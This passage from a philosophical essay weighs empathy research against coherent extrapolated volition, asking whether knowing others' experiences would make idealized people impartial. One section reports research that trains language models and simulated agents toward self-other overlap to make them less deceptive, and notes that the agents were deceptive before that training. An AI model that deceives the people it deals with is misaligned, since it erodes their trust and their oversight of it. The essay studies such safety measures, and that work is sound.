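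But people may not respond equally even when they get similar information about everyone. *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues, 2013) describes evidence that seeing someone in pain activates brain regions involved in one's own pain, and does so more strongly if the person belongs to one's own racial group. This isn't direct evidence about how much people care, because brain activity can vary without concern varying with it. If the activity does reflect how fully people represent the pain, an agent who represented everyone's pain at full strength would not have this bias. But, as with distance in Hume's account of sympathy, that would be true only because we had specified full strength.

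Reasoning may help where empathy is partial. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that the two conflict. A donor can feel deeply for one child in a photograph and still work out that her money would help ten children elsewhere. An idealized agent might also get from concern to impartiality like this, but he would need to reason in a particular way as well as know everyone's experiences.

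### How accurately people imagine each other

Experiments in which people imagine others' experiences tell us little about the effects of knowing those experiences if people imagine them badly. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked 336 people whether taking another person's perspective would help in various tests of understanding, and 68 per cent predicted that it would. They then ran 25 experiments in which participants tried to read emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot liars, and guess which films or activities their partners would like. Overall, participants who tried to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse than those who didn't. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, so the average perspective taker did worse than about 59 per cent of the comparison group. Perspective takers relied less on their own opinions when they guessed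 somebody else's, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner had to guess how far the other would agree with 20 statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were their partner, while others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements. A comparison group used whatever method they liked. The writers got 4.0 of the 20 answers exactly right on average and the comparison group got 4.9, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the writers did significantly worse when scored by how far off each guess was. Those who had asked about every statement got 8.6 exactly right. People in all the groups thought they had done far better, estimating between 12.6 and 14.8 on average, and those who had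 asked were hardly more confident than those who hadn't.

This result would not have surprised Hare, who distrusted imagination as a source of knowledge about other people. It also makes the findings of McAuliffe and colleagues less damaging to his side. Telling participants to imagine a stranger's feelings gives them no new information about her. If their picture of her became no more accurate, it makes sense that they felt no more concern. A better test of whether knowledge brings concern would have to give participants more knowledge of the other person.

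### People who have been through it themselves

*Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) reports four studies which suggest that having had a similar experience can make people less accurate about someone's emotions, and that feeling similar to another person makes people worse at recognizing that person's negative emotions. For example, a woman whose father died suddenly may hear only grief when a friend talks about losing hers, although the friend nursed her father for years and is mostly exhausted. In a survey described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, however, 80 per cent of 400 Americans expected a similar experience to help people understand somebody's emotions more accurately.

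Having suffered in the same way as someone else often makes people kinder to them. Earlier researchers found that people who had acne as teenagers felt more compassion for an adolescent with acne. People who had suffered abuse as children were more likely than others to say they would step in if they saw a child being abused. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) thought that this effect might change when the other person fails to cope.

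Their first study took place at a polar plunge, where people jump into icy water. The 54 participants read about Pat, who badly wanted to take part but left because he couldn't stand waiting in the cold. Their opinion of him depended partly on when they read the story. Those who read it before their own plunge rated their compassion for him at 4.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.54 for those who read it in the week afterwards. The second group also felt more contempt for him, at 2.98 compared with 1.90.

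Ruttan and colleagues also tested whether people who had done the plunge rightly thought less of Pat's excuse because the plunge was easier than they had expected. They asked 135 students to rate the competence of an employee who had become too tired to finish a memory test, which involved memorizing nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes. Students who were still tired from taking the same test gave him 54 out of 100 on average, students who had taken it a week before gave him 42, and students who had never taken it gave him 47. The first two groups both knew how hard the test was, so the difference between their ratings can't simply be due to the test being easier than it looked.

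The pattern was similar for unemployment. Among 227 people who read about a jobless man who started selling drugs, those who were unemployed felt the most compassion (5.15 out of 7), and those who had once been unemployed felt the least (4.36). People who had never been unemployed were in between (4.78). The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to unemployment, so other differences between the groups may have played a part. Those who had found work again also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, which seemed to partly explain their lower compassion.

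A study of bullying showed that the effect is limited. Its 323 participants read about a bullied student who either kept enduring the bullying or attacked the bullies and other students nearby. When he became violent, people who had been bullied themselves felt less compassion for him than people who hadn't (4.89 versus 5.43). When he endured it, they felt slightly more (5.98 versus 5.68), though this difference could be due to chance. Most people didn't expect former victims to be harsher. When Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent student less, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying.

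The researchers explain this by how people remember feelings. A woman who has got over a divorce can remember that it was the worst year of her life but can't bring back how it felt, so she underestimates how strongly it affected her. She also knows that she got through it. Together, these make her wonder why a colleague in the middle of a divorce can't keep his temper at work.

These findings fit the idea that concern depends on fully representing an experience, and that having gone through it is not enough. The man who had a migraine last year still knows, in one sense, what it is like. But if he can't recall it at full strength, he may be less patient with his neighbour than someone who has never had one. An idealized agent who represented her pain at full strength would not make this mistake. He would also know how much harder it was for her than for him, so he would have less reason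 to think she should just put up with it. However, tired students may have been lenient because someone who is struggling with a test has an interest in believing that nobody should be blamed for giving up.

### Disliked players and psychopathic offenders

Brain scans offer some evidence about how people represent others' experiences, though researchers have to infer feelings from brain activity. According to *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, regions such as the anterior insula became active both when people felt pain and when they saw a signal that someone else was feeling it. But the somatosensory cortices, which process bodily sensations, became active only when people felt pain themselves. So even kind, healthy volunteers represented another person's pain only in part.

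In 2006, Singer and colleagues studied how people respond when someone they dislike is in pain. Volunteers played a money game with actors who treated them either fairly or unfairly, and then watched the actors receive painful stimulation. Both men and women showed activity in pain-related brain areas when a fair player was in pain. When an unfair player was in pain, the men showed much less of this activity and more activity in areas associated with reward. The reward-related activity was greater in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge.

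The men knew that the unfair player was in pain, and some of them apparently enjoyed it. This fits Hume's view that another person's misery can please us, and it counts against the idea that knowing about someone's pain is enough to make us care about it. But it isn't a clear case of fully representing pain without caring. If weaker activity in pain-related brain areas means that the men pictured the pain less fully, Hare's defenders can say that dislike kept them from fully representing it.

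People with psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, might be a better test. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned psychopathic offenders and a comparison group while they watched clips of a hand being hurt, and again while they felt similar pain themselves. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* explains that when the offenders simply watched, they showed less of the brain activity involved in feeling pain themselves than the comparison group did. When the experimenters asked them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, their responses became much more like the comparison group's. Meffert's group concluded that the offenders could represent another person's pain but didn't do so spontaneously.

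*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that many earlier studies only recorded how psychopathic people responded while they passively watched. Such studies show how these people normally respond but don't test what they are capable of. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites research in which psychopathic people could deliberately take another person's perspective but didn't do so automatically. However, *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* describes a study in which people looked at pictures of bodily harm and imagined it happening to themselves or to somebody else. When they imagined it happening to somebody else, those with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. So they may have represented other people's pain less fully even when they tried.

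Williams thought that cruel people understand their victims' feelings much as kind people do. Meffert's findings support him to some extent, since psychopathic offenders seem able to form something like the usual representation of pain. But the same findings also give Hare's side some support. If the offenders were callous partly because they didn't normally picture other people's pain, idealized versions of them who always pictured it might be less callous. We can't settle this from the scans, because they show whether a man's brain responded to the hurt hand, not whether he would have tried to protect it.

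### Training language models to represent self and others alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) at the company AE Studio tried to make AI systems more honest by using self-other overlap, an idea from neuroscientific research on empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they give a model pairs of inputs, one about itself and one about somebody else, and train it to make its internal representations of the two more alike. They reasoned that a system that represents others much as it represents itself will tend to deceive them less. They also tested the method on agents that learn by trial and error in simple simulated environments, which became significantly less deceptive. The result is early, and the researchers say the long-term effects need further study.

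The experiment measures what the systems do, so it is not evidence about experiential knowledge. A model can have similar internal patterns for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" without knowing what pain is like. The patterns might be alike because the training made the model ignore the difference between the two sentences. Making them alike also doesn't ensure that the model represents the other person accurately. If it treats her as a copy of itself, it will be wrong about her wherever they differ, much as people are wrong when they assume that their partners share their opinions.

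Honesty is also narrower than benevolence. Suppose a burglar asks a model which room the jewellery is in. If the model treats his wish to find it much like a wish of its own, it may tell him the truth, which would be honest but unkind to the owner. An experiment on the third or fourth step would have to check whether the model gave weight to the interests of the people its answer affects, including people outside the conversation.

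### From partial to full knowledge

The participants in these studies knew fairly little about very few people. They had heard a radio interview, looked at a photograph of a face, or at most lived with someone for many years. So whenever they failed to care, Hare's defenders can say it was because they didn't know enough. The people who had been in the icy water could no longer feel the cold, the people who moved Sheri up the list hadn't imagined the other children, and the offenders weren't picturing the hurt hand until they were asked to.

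Each of these explanations is plausible, but a defender could give a similar one whatever the results had been. If full representation includes having the other person's wish, no experiment could count against the defender's view. If it only requires an accurate and vivid picture, experiments could at least show whether people care more as their picture improves. Researchers could tell participants more and more about the same stranger, and check at each stage how accurately they understand her and how much they would give up for her. Eyal and colleagues measured accuracy but not concern, while McAuliffe and colleagues pooled results about concern.

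Even a clear trend would not settle whether complete knowledge would make someone impartial. If a man's concern rose from 2 to 4 and then to 5 as he learned more about his neighbour, it might eventually reach 10, the strength of her own wish, or it might level off at 6 or even start to fall. Hare's critics can't simply extend a trend either, because students' weaker concern for people who seem different from them is weak evidence about someone who knew everybody completely.

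Better measurements wouldn't settle the question either, because nearly all the participants presumably cared a little about other people before the experiment began. If they came to care more as they learned more, Hare's defenders could say that the knowledge had produced the concern, and Humeans could say that it had only informed a concern they already had. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give complete knowledge of somebody's pain to people who had no concern for others to start with. Psychopathic offenders may come closest, but even they may care about someone, and nobody knows how to give them that knowledge.

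## What this implies for extrapolated volition

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would model the mind of every living person, work out what each would want under idealizing conditions, and act where those wishes agreed. It would have to predict how people would change if they knew far more than anyone knows now, which psychologists can't test. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes could replace the procedure with something else, such as a constitution, or shut the AI down. If extrapolated people turned out to be selfish, they would still be the ones choosing any rules that replaced CEV.

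### What each condition could supply

CEV's idealized people know more, think faster, are more the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together.

The example of Fred and the diamond shows how knowing more can correct a factual mistake. In a later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people know everything the AI knows. That would include what a migraine is like only if the AI knows this. A machine that predicts people without feeling anything could give the man with the drill every fact it has about migraines, and he still wouldn't know what one is like, just as Mary in her black-and-white room didn't know what seeing color is like. If the designers do include experiential knowledge, people can reach the first step, full representation. They also reach the second if Hare was right about conditional reflection, though on Daskal's restricted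 principle the result still depends on the values they start with.

Yudkowsky illustrates thinking faster with a man who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. More thought gives him a better means to the same end, but it can also show people that their views conflict. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but all right to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If Giovanni gave up the suits, he would move towards the fourth step. But Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would rather give up the belief that the cases are alike, which would let him go on buying suits.

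The third condition could do the most to make people benevolent. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the AI leaves it out of his volition. A man who wishes he cared about strangers as much as himself would likewise do so once extrapolated, which would take him through the third and fourth steps. But people also wish to change in other directions, as when a debt collector wishes he were less soft on people who cry.

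Carlsmith questions whether a wish of this kind should automatically take priority. His example is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't have it. Most of us would side with her wish not to have the desire. But both are her desires, and he asks why one should count for more because it is about the other.

The last condition has the AI predict how people would influence one another, since nobody grows up in isolation. Yudkowsky hoped that this would bring in the social forces that make people nicer. These forces might lead people to agree on terms of the kind Gibbard describes, and to care more about those they had grown up with. However, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to doubt that such forces would help everyone. Mistreated groups have often won better treatment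 by protesting, going on strike and persuading others. Chickens, which people slaughter at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't do any of this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

### How the AI would combine people's wishes

None of these conditions requires anyone to give equal weight to other people's interests. The AI would count everyone's volition fairly, but many of the wishes it counted could be selfish.

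The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. By "muddled" he meant self-contradictory, like a man who would complain whether or not he got a banana. He also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen. Before he had finished the essay, he had begun to doubt that these rules belonged in the first version of the procedure. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the idea as laying the possible results of everyone's reflection on top of one another and seeing what has the most coherent support.

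He also gave a reason to expect kind wishes to do well. In Belfast, he wrote, Catholics and Protestants hated each other, so their wishes cancelled out, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so theirs added up. But hatred cancels out only if it is mutual. If nine villages all hate a tenth, their hatred adds up too. Love for particular people can also cancel out, as when every parent wants the last place at a good school for their own child.

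### A toy case with 100 people and 100 animals

Suppose an AI has a fixed stock of resources to divide. It extrapolates the wishes of 100 people but not those of 100 animals. Of the people, 70 want everything for themselves, and 30 want equal shares for all 200 beings.

One simple method is to average what people want, so that each person in effect decides what happens to a hundredth of the stock. The 30 then control 30 per cent of the stock and give half of their share to the animals, who get 15 per cent of the total. If everyone were fully impartial, the animals would get 50 per cent.

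| Who | Share under averaging | Share under full impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 70 selfish people | 1.15% | 0.5% |
| Each of the 30 impartial people | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Each animal | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| All the animals together | 15% | 50% |

If all 100 people were selfish, each would get 1 per cent. Someone who looked only at the people's shares might conclude that the people were impartial, although the animals would get nothing. So selfish wishes can produce equal shares for those the AI counts and still leave out everyone else.

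Yudkowsky's rule looks for coherence rather than an average, and it could turn out better or worse for the animals. Each of the 70 selfish people wants to have everything, so they disagree with one another as much as with the 30 who want equal shares for all 200 beings. Equal shares would then be the only plan with more than one supporter. But 70 people oppose it, and strong opposition counts against coherence, so the AI might do nothing. The selfish people might also agree on a second-best plan. If they divided everything among the 100 people, each would get 1 per cent, twice what the 30 are offering, and the animals would get nothing. If they shut out the 30 as well, each would get about 1.43 per cent.

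Arbital's outlook for animals is more hopeful. If a superintelligence provided for people, most would probably gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. That is plausible if the majority is indifferent, but in the toy case the majority wants the animals' half for itself.

### Selfish and hateful outcomes

Yudkowsky discussed something close to the toy case, in which only 20 per cent of people are nice or would become nice once extrapolated. The other 80 per cent would be too selfish to vote to send themselves to hell. But they might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent sentient beings on it and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also rewrite the procedure to count only themselves. He called this "a real possibility".

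He guessed that most people do wish they were better, since the wish seems to exist in every culture, though he admitted that this intuition was worthless as reasoning. He also argued that anyone who thinks other people are rotten must be comparing them with something better, and that this standard comes from a human mind. Extrapolation would work through the part of you that reacts to a bad outcome with "Yuck". This is a good reply to someone who worries about the future, because the AI will take his worry into account. But if most people would feel nothing on seeing a simulation tortured, his disgust may not be enough to prevent the torture.

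As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He thought the programmers could switch the AI off but must not steer it. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer. If they learned more, they might be tempted to keep adjusting the AI until they liked the result.

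Hatred can do more damage than selfishness, even if very few people feel it. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, in which representatives bargain on everyone's behalf and a randomly chosen person decides everything if they can't agree. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the expected value of failing to agree is (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100), or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The other 99 per cent would do better to hand over all their resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Averaging people's wishes would be no safer, because the hateful 1 per cent could do more harm with their hundredth of the resources than everybody else did good with the rest.

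### Three forecasts

Royce would have expected knowledge alone to make extrapolated people altruistic, and Pearce expects the same of a superintelligence that understands other subjects. Forethought considers a view that would make this more likely, on which goodness is a quality of conscious experiences. Someone who has a good experience is then in direct contact with its goodness, and so tends to believe that the experience is good. On this view, a man who felt his neighbour's relief as her migraine ended would tend to see that it was good, whoever felt it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in the view but don't think anyone should be confident of it. Someone who accepted the view could still pursue good experiences only for himself.

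People might also avoid the knowledge that would change them. Forethought points out that someone may prefer not to learn a moral truth if believing it would push him to act against his interests. This could happen in CEV even though the AI decides what people learn, because Yudkowsky added that the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish. The man with the drill might guess that he would never drill again if he knew what a migraine was like, and ask the AI to leave that out. Carlsmith asks whether we should force the full facts on the idealized version of someone who would rather deceive himself, and it's hard to see what would justify that if the extrapolation is supposed to follow his own wishes.

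The second forecast is that more knowledge makes people altruistic only if they already care about others or wish they did. *On the limits of idealized values* gives another example. Denny is inclined to buy a grand piano with $10,000, though he knows the money would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives meant, he would want to donate. A Humean will say that Denny must have cared about strangers all along. Since most participants in the empathy experiments felt concern without anyone asking them to, there may be many people like Denny.

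Even a weak concern for others might have large effects if AI made everyone rich. Forethought explains that as people satisfy their wishes, the selfish ones usually weaken faster than the altruistic ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman always prefers to spend her first million pounds on herself and give away the rest. With a million pounds she gives nothing, but with a billion she gives away 99.9 per cent. She gives more because she has more than she wants to spend on herself, not because she has become more impartial.

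But some selfish wishes have no such limit. A person might want twice as many years of bliss, or more galaxies than his rival. According to Forethought, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion a year their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return, so great wealth does not reliably make people generous. The comparison isn't perfect, because no billionaire has wealth on the scale of galaxies, and none has gone through anything like extrapolation.

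The third forecast is that extrapolated people would stay partial. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests mattered more than anyone else's, and would spend the money differently. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. This shows that people don't defer to what they would think after long reflection, but it doesn't show that their extrapolated selves would stay partial, since in the example they become impartial.

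How much reflection it takes to become impartial still matters for CEV, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to give less weight to wishes that are far from a person's present ones. This "distance" increases with how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. If becoming impartial takes a thousand years of reflection, the AI would have little authority to act on the result, though it could more easily treat the result as a warning. If a person's extrapolated self were horrified by the slaughter of chickens, the AI might stop the slaughter, but it might not give chickens half of the world's resources.

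The second forecast fits the evidence best. There are clear cases of people whose concern for someone grows as they picture that person's situation better, but no clear case of knowledge producing concern where there was none. The second forecast is also compatible with much of the third, since Denny might give up his piano and still spend far more on his daughter than on any stranger.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

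CEV needs people's wishes to agree as well as to be kind. Carlsmith doubts that full information would be enough to produce agreement, even within one person. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, which are "kind of like happiness" but probably not conscious. Carlsmith himself would prefer happy puppies playing in the grass. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone wrong.

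The order in which someone learns things may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. They think it showed them a better way to live, while altruists who haven't read it would call it brainwashing. A man who read it before learning what his neighbour's migraines were like might respond to them differently than if he had read it afterwards. Carlsmith's broader, Humean worry is that if imperfect knowledge can't settle which of their conflicting values people should give up, perfect knowledge can't either. He allows that many ways of idealizing a person might still produce roughly the same values, or at least agree on a good deal. For example, few versions of anyone would want to eat as many bricks as possible.

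Forethought argues that people's broad agreement today is little evidence of what they would eventually want. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, partly because they are useful for so many other things. Once everybody has plenty of both, people may want very different things for their own sake. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who became utilitarians and valued only pleasure could disagree about which experiences were best, and which kinds of brain or machine produced them most efficiently.

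Forethought describes three possibilities for how values might converge under good conditions: hardly anyone converges with anyone else, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or a large share of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many people hold the second view, but they think it is the least likely of the three because what humans share is too vague to lead them all to exactly the same values. A force strong enough to do that, such as much better arguments for the true moral view, would probably affect other minds too.

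CEV could work with less agreement than they have in mind. They ask whether people would agree on nearly the best possible future, whereas Yudkowsky thought the AI might provide only "emergency first aid" and leave most things for people to decide. According to Arbital, it could prevent a paperclip maximizer from eating people without deciding anything about pizza toppings. But people could agree on that without being benevolent, since even a selfish person doesn't want to be eaten.

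People who disagree can also trade. In an example from Forethought, most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a small group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere, so the small group takes all the other galaxies. Each side gets nearly everything it wants. A few people who cared about digital minds might bargain for better treatment of them in the same way, if others had to give up little. But someone could also threaten to mistreat animals unless people who care about them hand over resources, and kind people would have the most to lose.

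### Relying on knowledge

If designers can't be sure that knowledge would make people impartial, they can rely on knowledge anyway, build impartiality in, or extrapolate the volition of other beings as well as living humans. The main reason to rely on knowledge is that designers who favour their own values may be wrong. Yudkowsky says that if terrorists were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future, he would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include everyone else in the extrapolation. He therefore thinks he should do the same. He also points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they had built their own moral views into an AI, they might have made that prejudice permanent.

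Relying on knowledge to make people kind also spares designers from adding a rule that forces kindness. If people would become kind anyway, the rule would only introduce new chances of error.

The risk falls on beings the extrapolated people turn out not to care about. Arbital describes a hypothetical world in which 90 per cent of extrapolated people would happily own artificial minds as slaves. Letting everyone's wishes count would be unfair to those minds, even though the builders might want to do it because it seems fair.

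### Building impartiality in

If the first attempt failed, Yudkowsky was prepared to extrapolate something else, such as an idealized generic human with "an initial push toward altruism". He would allow the programmers at most three tries, because programmers who kept trying until they got a future they liked would be choosing it themselves.

A requirement of equal weight would give the animals in the toy case their 50 per cent whatever the 70 wanted. It would also protect beings that have no vote and no way to complain. But the more requirements the designers add, the less the result depends on what people want. Carlsmith asks why an idealized self should be empathetic or imagine things vividly, or why it should judge in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one". The facts don't settle this, so choosing these traits is a value judgment. Yudkowsky thought that if he wrote down ten rights for the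 AI to protect, he would get at least three of them wrong. Requiring impartiality could be a similar mistake. Many parents would say they want to care more about their own children than about other people's, and they might still say so after any amount of reflection.

Arbital proposes a compromise in which the AI first extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the people who helped build it and asks them only whether the first result is acceptable. If it isn't, the AI repeats the extrapolation but removes any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would not care about others' welfare or extrapolate their wishes. The contributors vote again, and if they reject the new result, the AI shuts down. People left out of the second extrapolation can't easily complain, since they would have done the same to everyone else.

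In the toy case this would remove the 70 and give the animals half of everything. But someone who cares slightly about others would probably pass, since the test removes people who don't care about others at all. Suppose each of the 70 wanted 99 per cent for himself and 1 per cent spread evenly over the other 199 beings. If they all passed, averaging would give the animals about 15.4 per cent, hardly more than before. So the test comes closer to requiring the third step than the fourth.

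### Widening whose volition counts

Designers could instead extrapolate the animals' volitions along with the people's. If each of the 100 animals also wanted everything for itself, averaging over all 200 beings would give the animals 57.5 per cent, even though no one cared more about others than before. The animals would no longer depend on whether 30 people cared about them. But any being the designers left out, such as one not yet born, would be as badly off as the animals were before.

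Arbital replies that caring about an animal's welfare doesn't commit anyone to giving it a vote. Extrapolated animals might have preferences that nobody would want to carry out, such as becoming god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals. Including animals in the extrapolated group from the start would also lock in a judgment that people might later reject. If people would come to care about mammals after enough thought, the people's extrapolated wishes could protect the mammals. This argument is strong if reflection makes people care, but if it doesn't, the animals get no protection.

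It is also unclear what extrapolating an animal would involve. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it had full information, and doubts that the resulting giant mind would have much authority over what is good for the ant. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about babies. A six-month-old doesn't have the aim of growing into an adult, so an AI that extrapolated the baby in isolation might produce something very strange.

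Arbital also gives a political reason for leaving animals out. They didn't help build the AI and can't get angry about being excluded, so "everyone alive today" is a natural group for people to agree on. But young children and uncontacted tribes can't vote for or against an AI project either, and Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless people would be unkind. That reason seems to apply to animals too. A reader comments on the page that people could argue for many other groups and weights. For example, a rich person might want votes in proportion to influence, while an old-fashioned person might want to include everyone who has ever lived.

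### Whose experiences to show, and how vividly

Designers who rely on knowledge to make people impartial still have to decide which experiences people get to know. Suppose an AI gives Denny an hour as a child with malaria and a one-line summary of life as a chicken on a farm. He will probably want to give his money to the child. If it had given him an hour as the chicken and a one-line summary of malaria, he might have wanted to give it to the chickens. He would have chosen freely each time, but the designers would already have set how much each group counted in his decision, much as Batson's experimenters did when they got people to feel empathy for Sheri and not for the other children on the list.

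Treating all experiences alike would not solve this, because there are several ways to do it. If the AI showed Denny an hour of each individual's experience, chickens would take up far more of the time than humans, but with an hour for each species, humans would get no more time than any one species of beetle. The AI would also need a way to compare a chicken's fear with a person's before it could show both at full strength. How it settled these questions would influence how much Denny came to care about each species.

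Showing people these experiences might also do harm. Yudkowsky considered the objection that an AI might have to simulate people in such detail that the simulations became persons. If so, a simulated migraine could hurt as much as a real one. Suppose each of the 100 people in the toy case had to represent the worst day of each of the other 199 beings. If every representation were as bad as the original, the AI would create 19,900 terrible days to learn what people thought of the 200 original ones. Forethought expects that with advanced AI each person could run billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought, so the real number might be far larger.

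Yudkowsky thought that an AI might predict people well enough without sentient simulations. People imagine one another without creating new people, and a whole population's wishes may be easier to predict than one person's. But he worried that banning sentient simulations could bias the results or prevent the AI from extrapolating some moral decisions. The ban would be a particular problem for anyone who expects full representation to make people kinder. For example, the AI would have to predict how a man using a drill would respond to fully knowing his neighbour's migraine, without letting any simulated version of him feel it. If only feeling the pain would make him stop, a painless approximation might wrongly predict that he would keep drilling.
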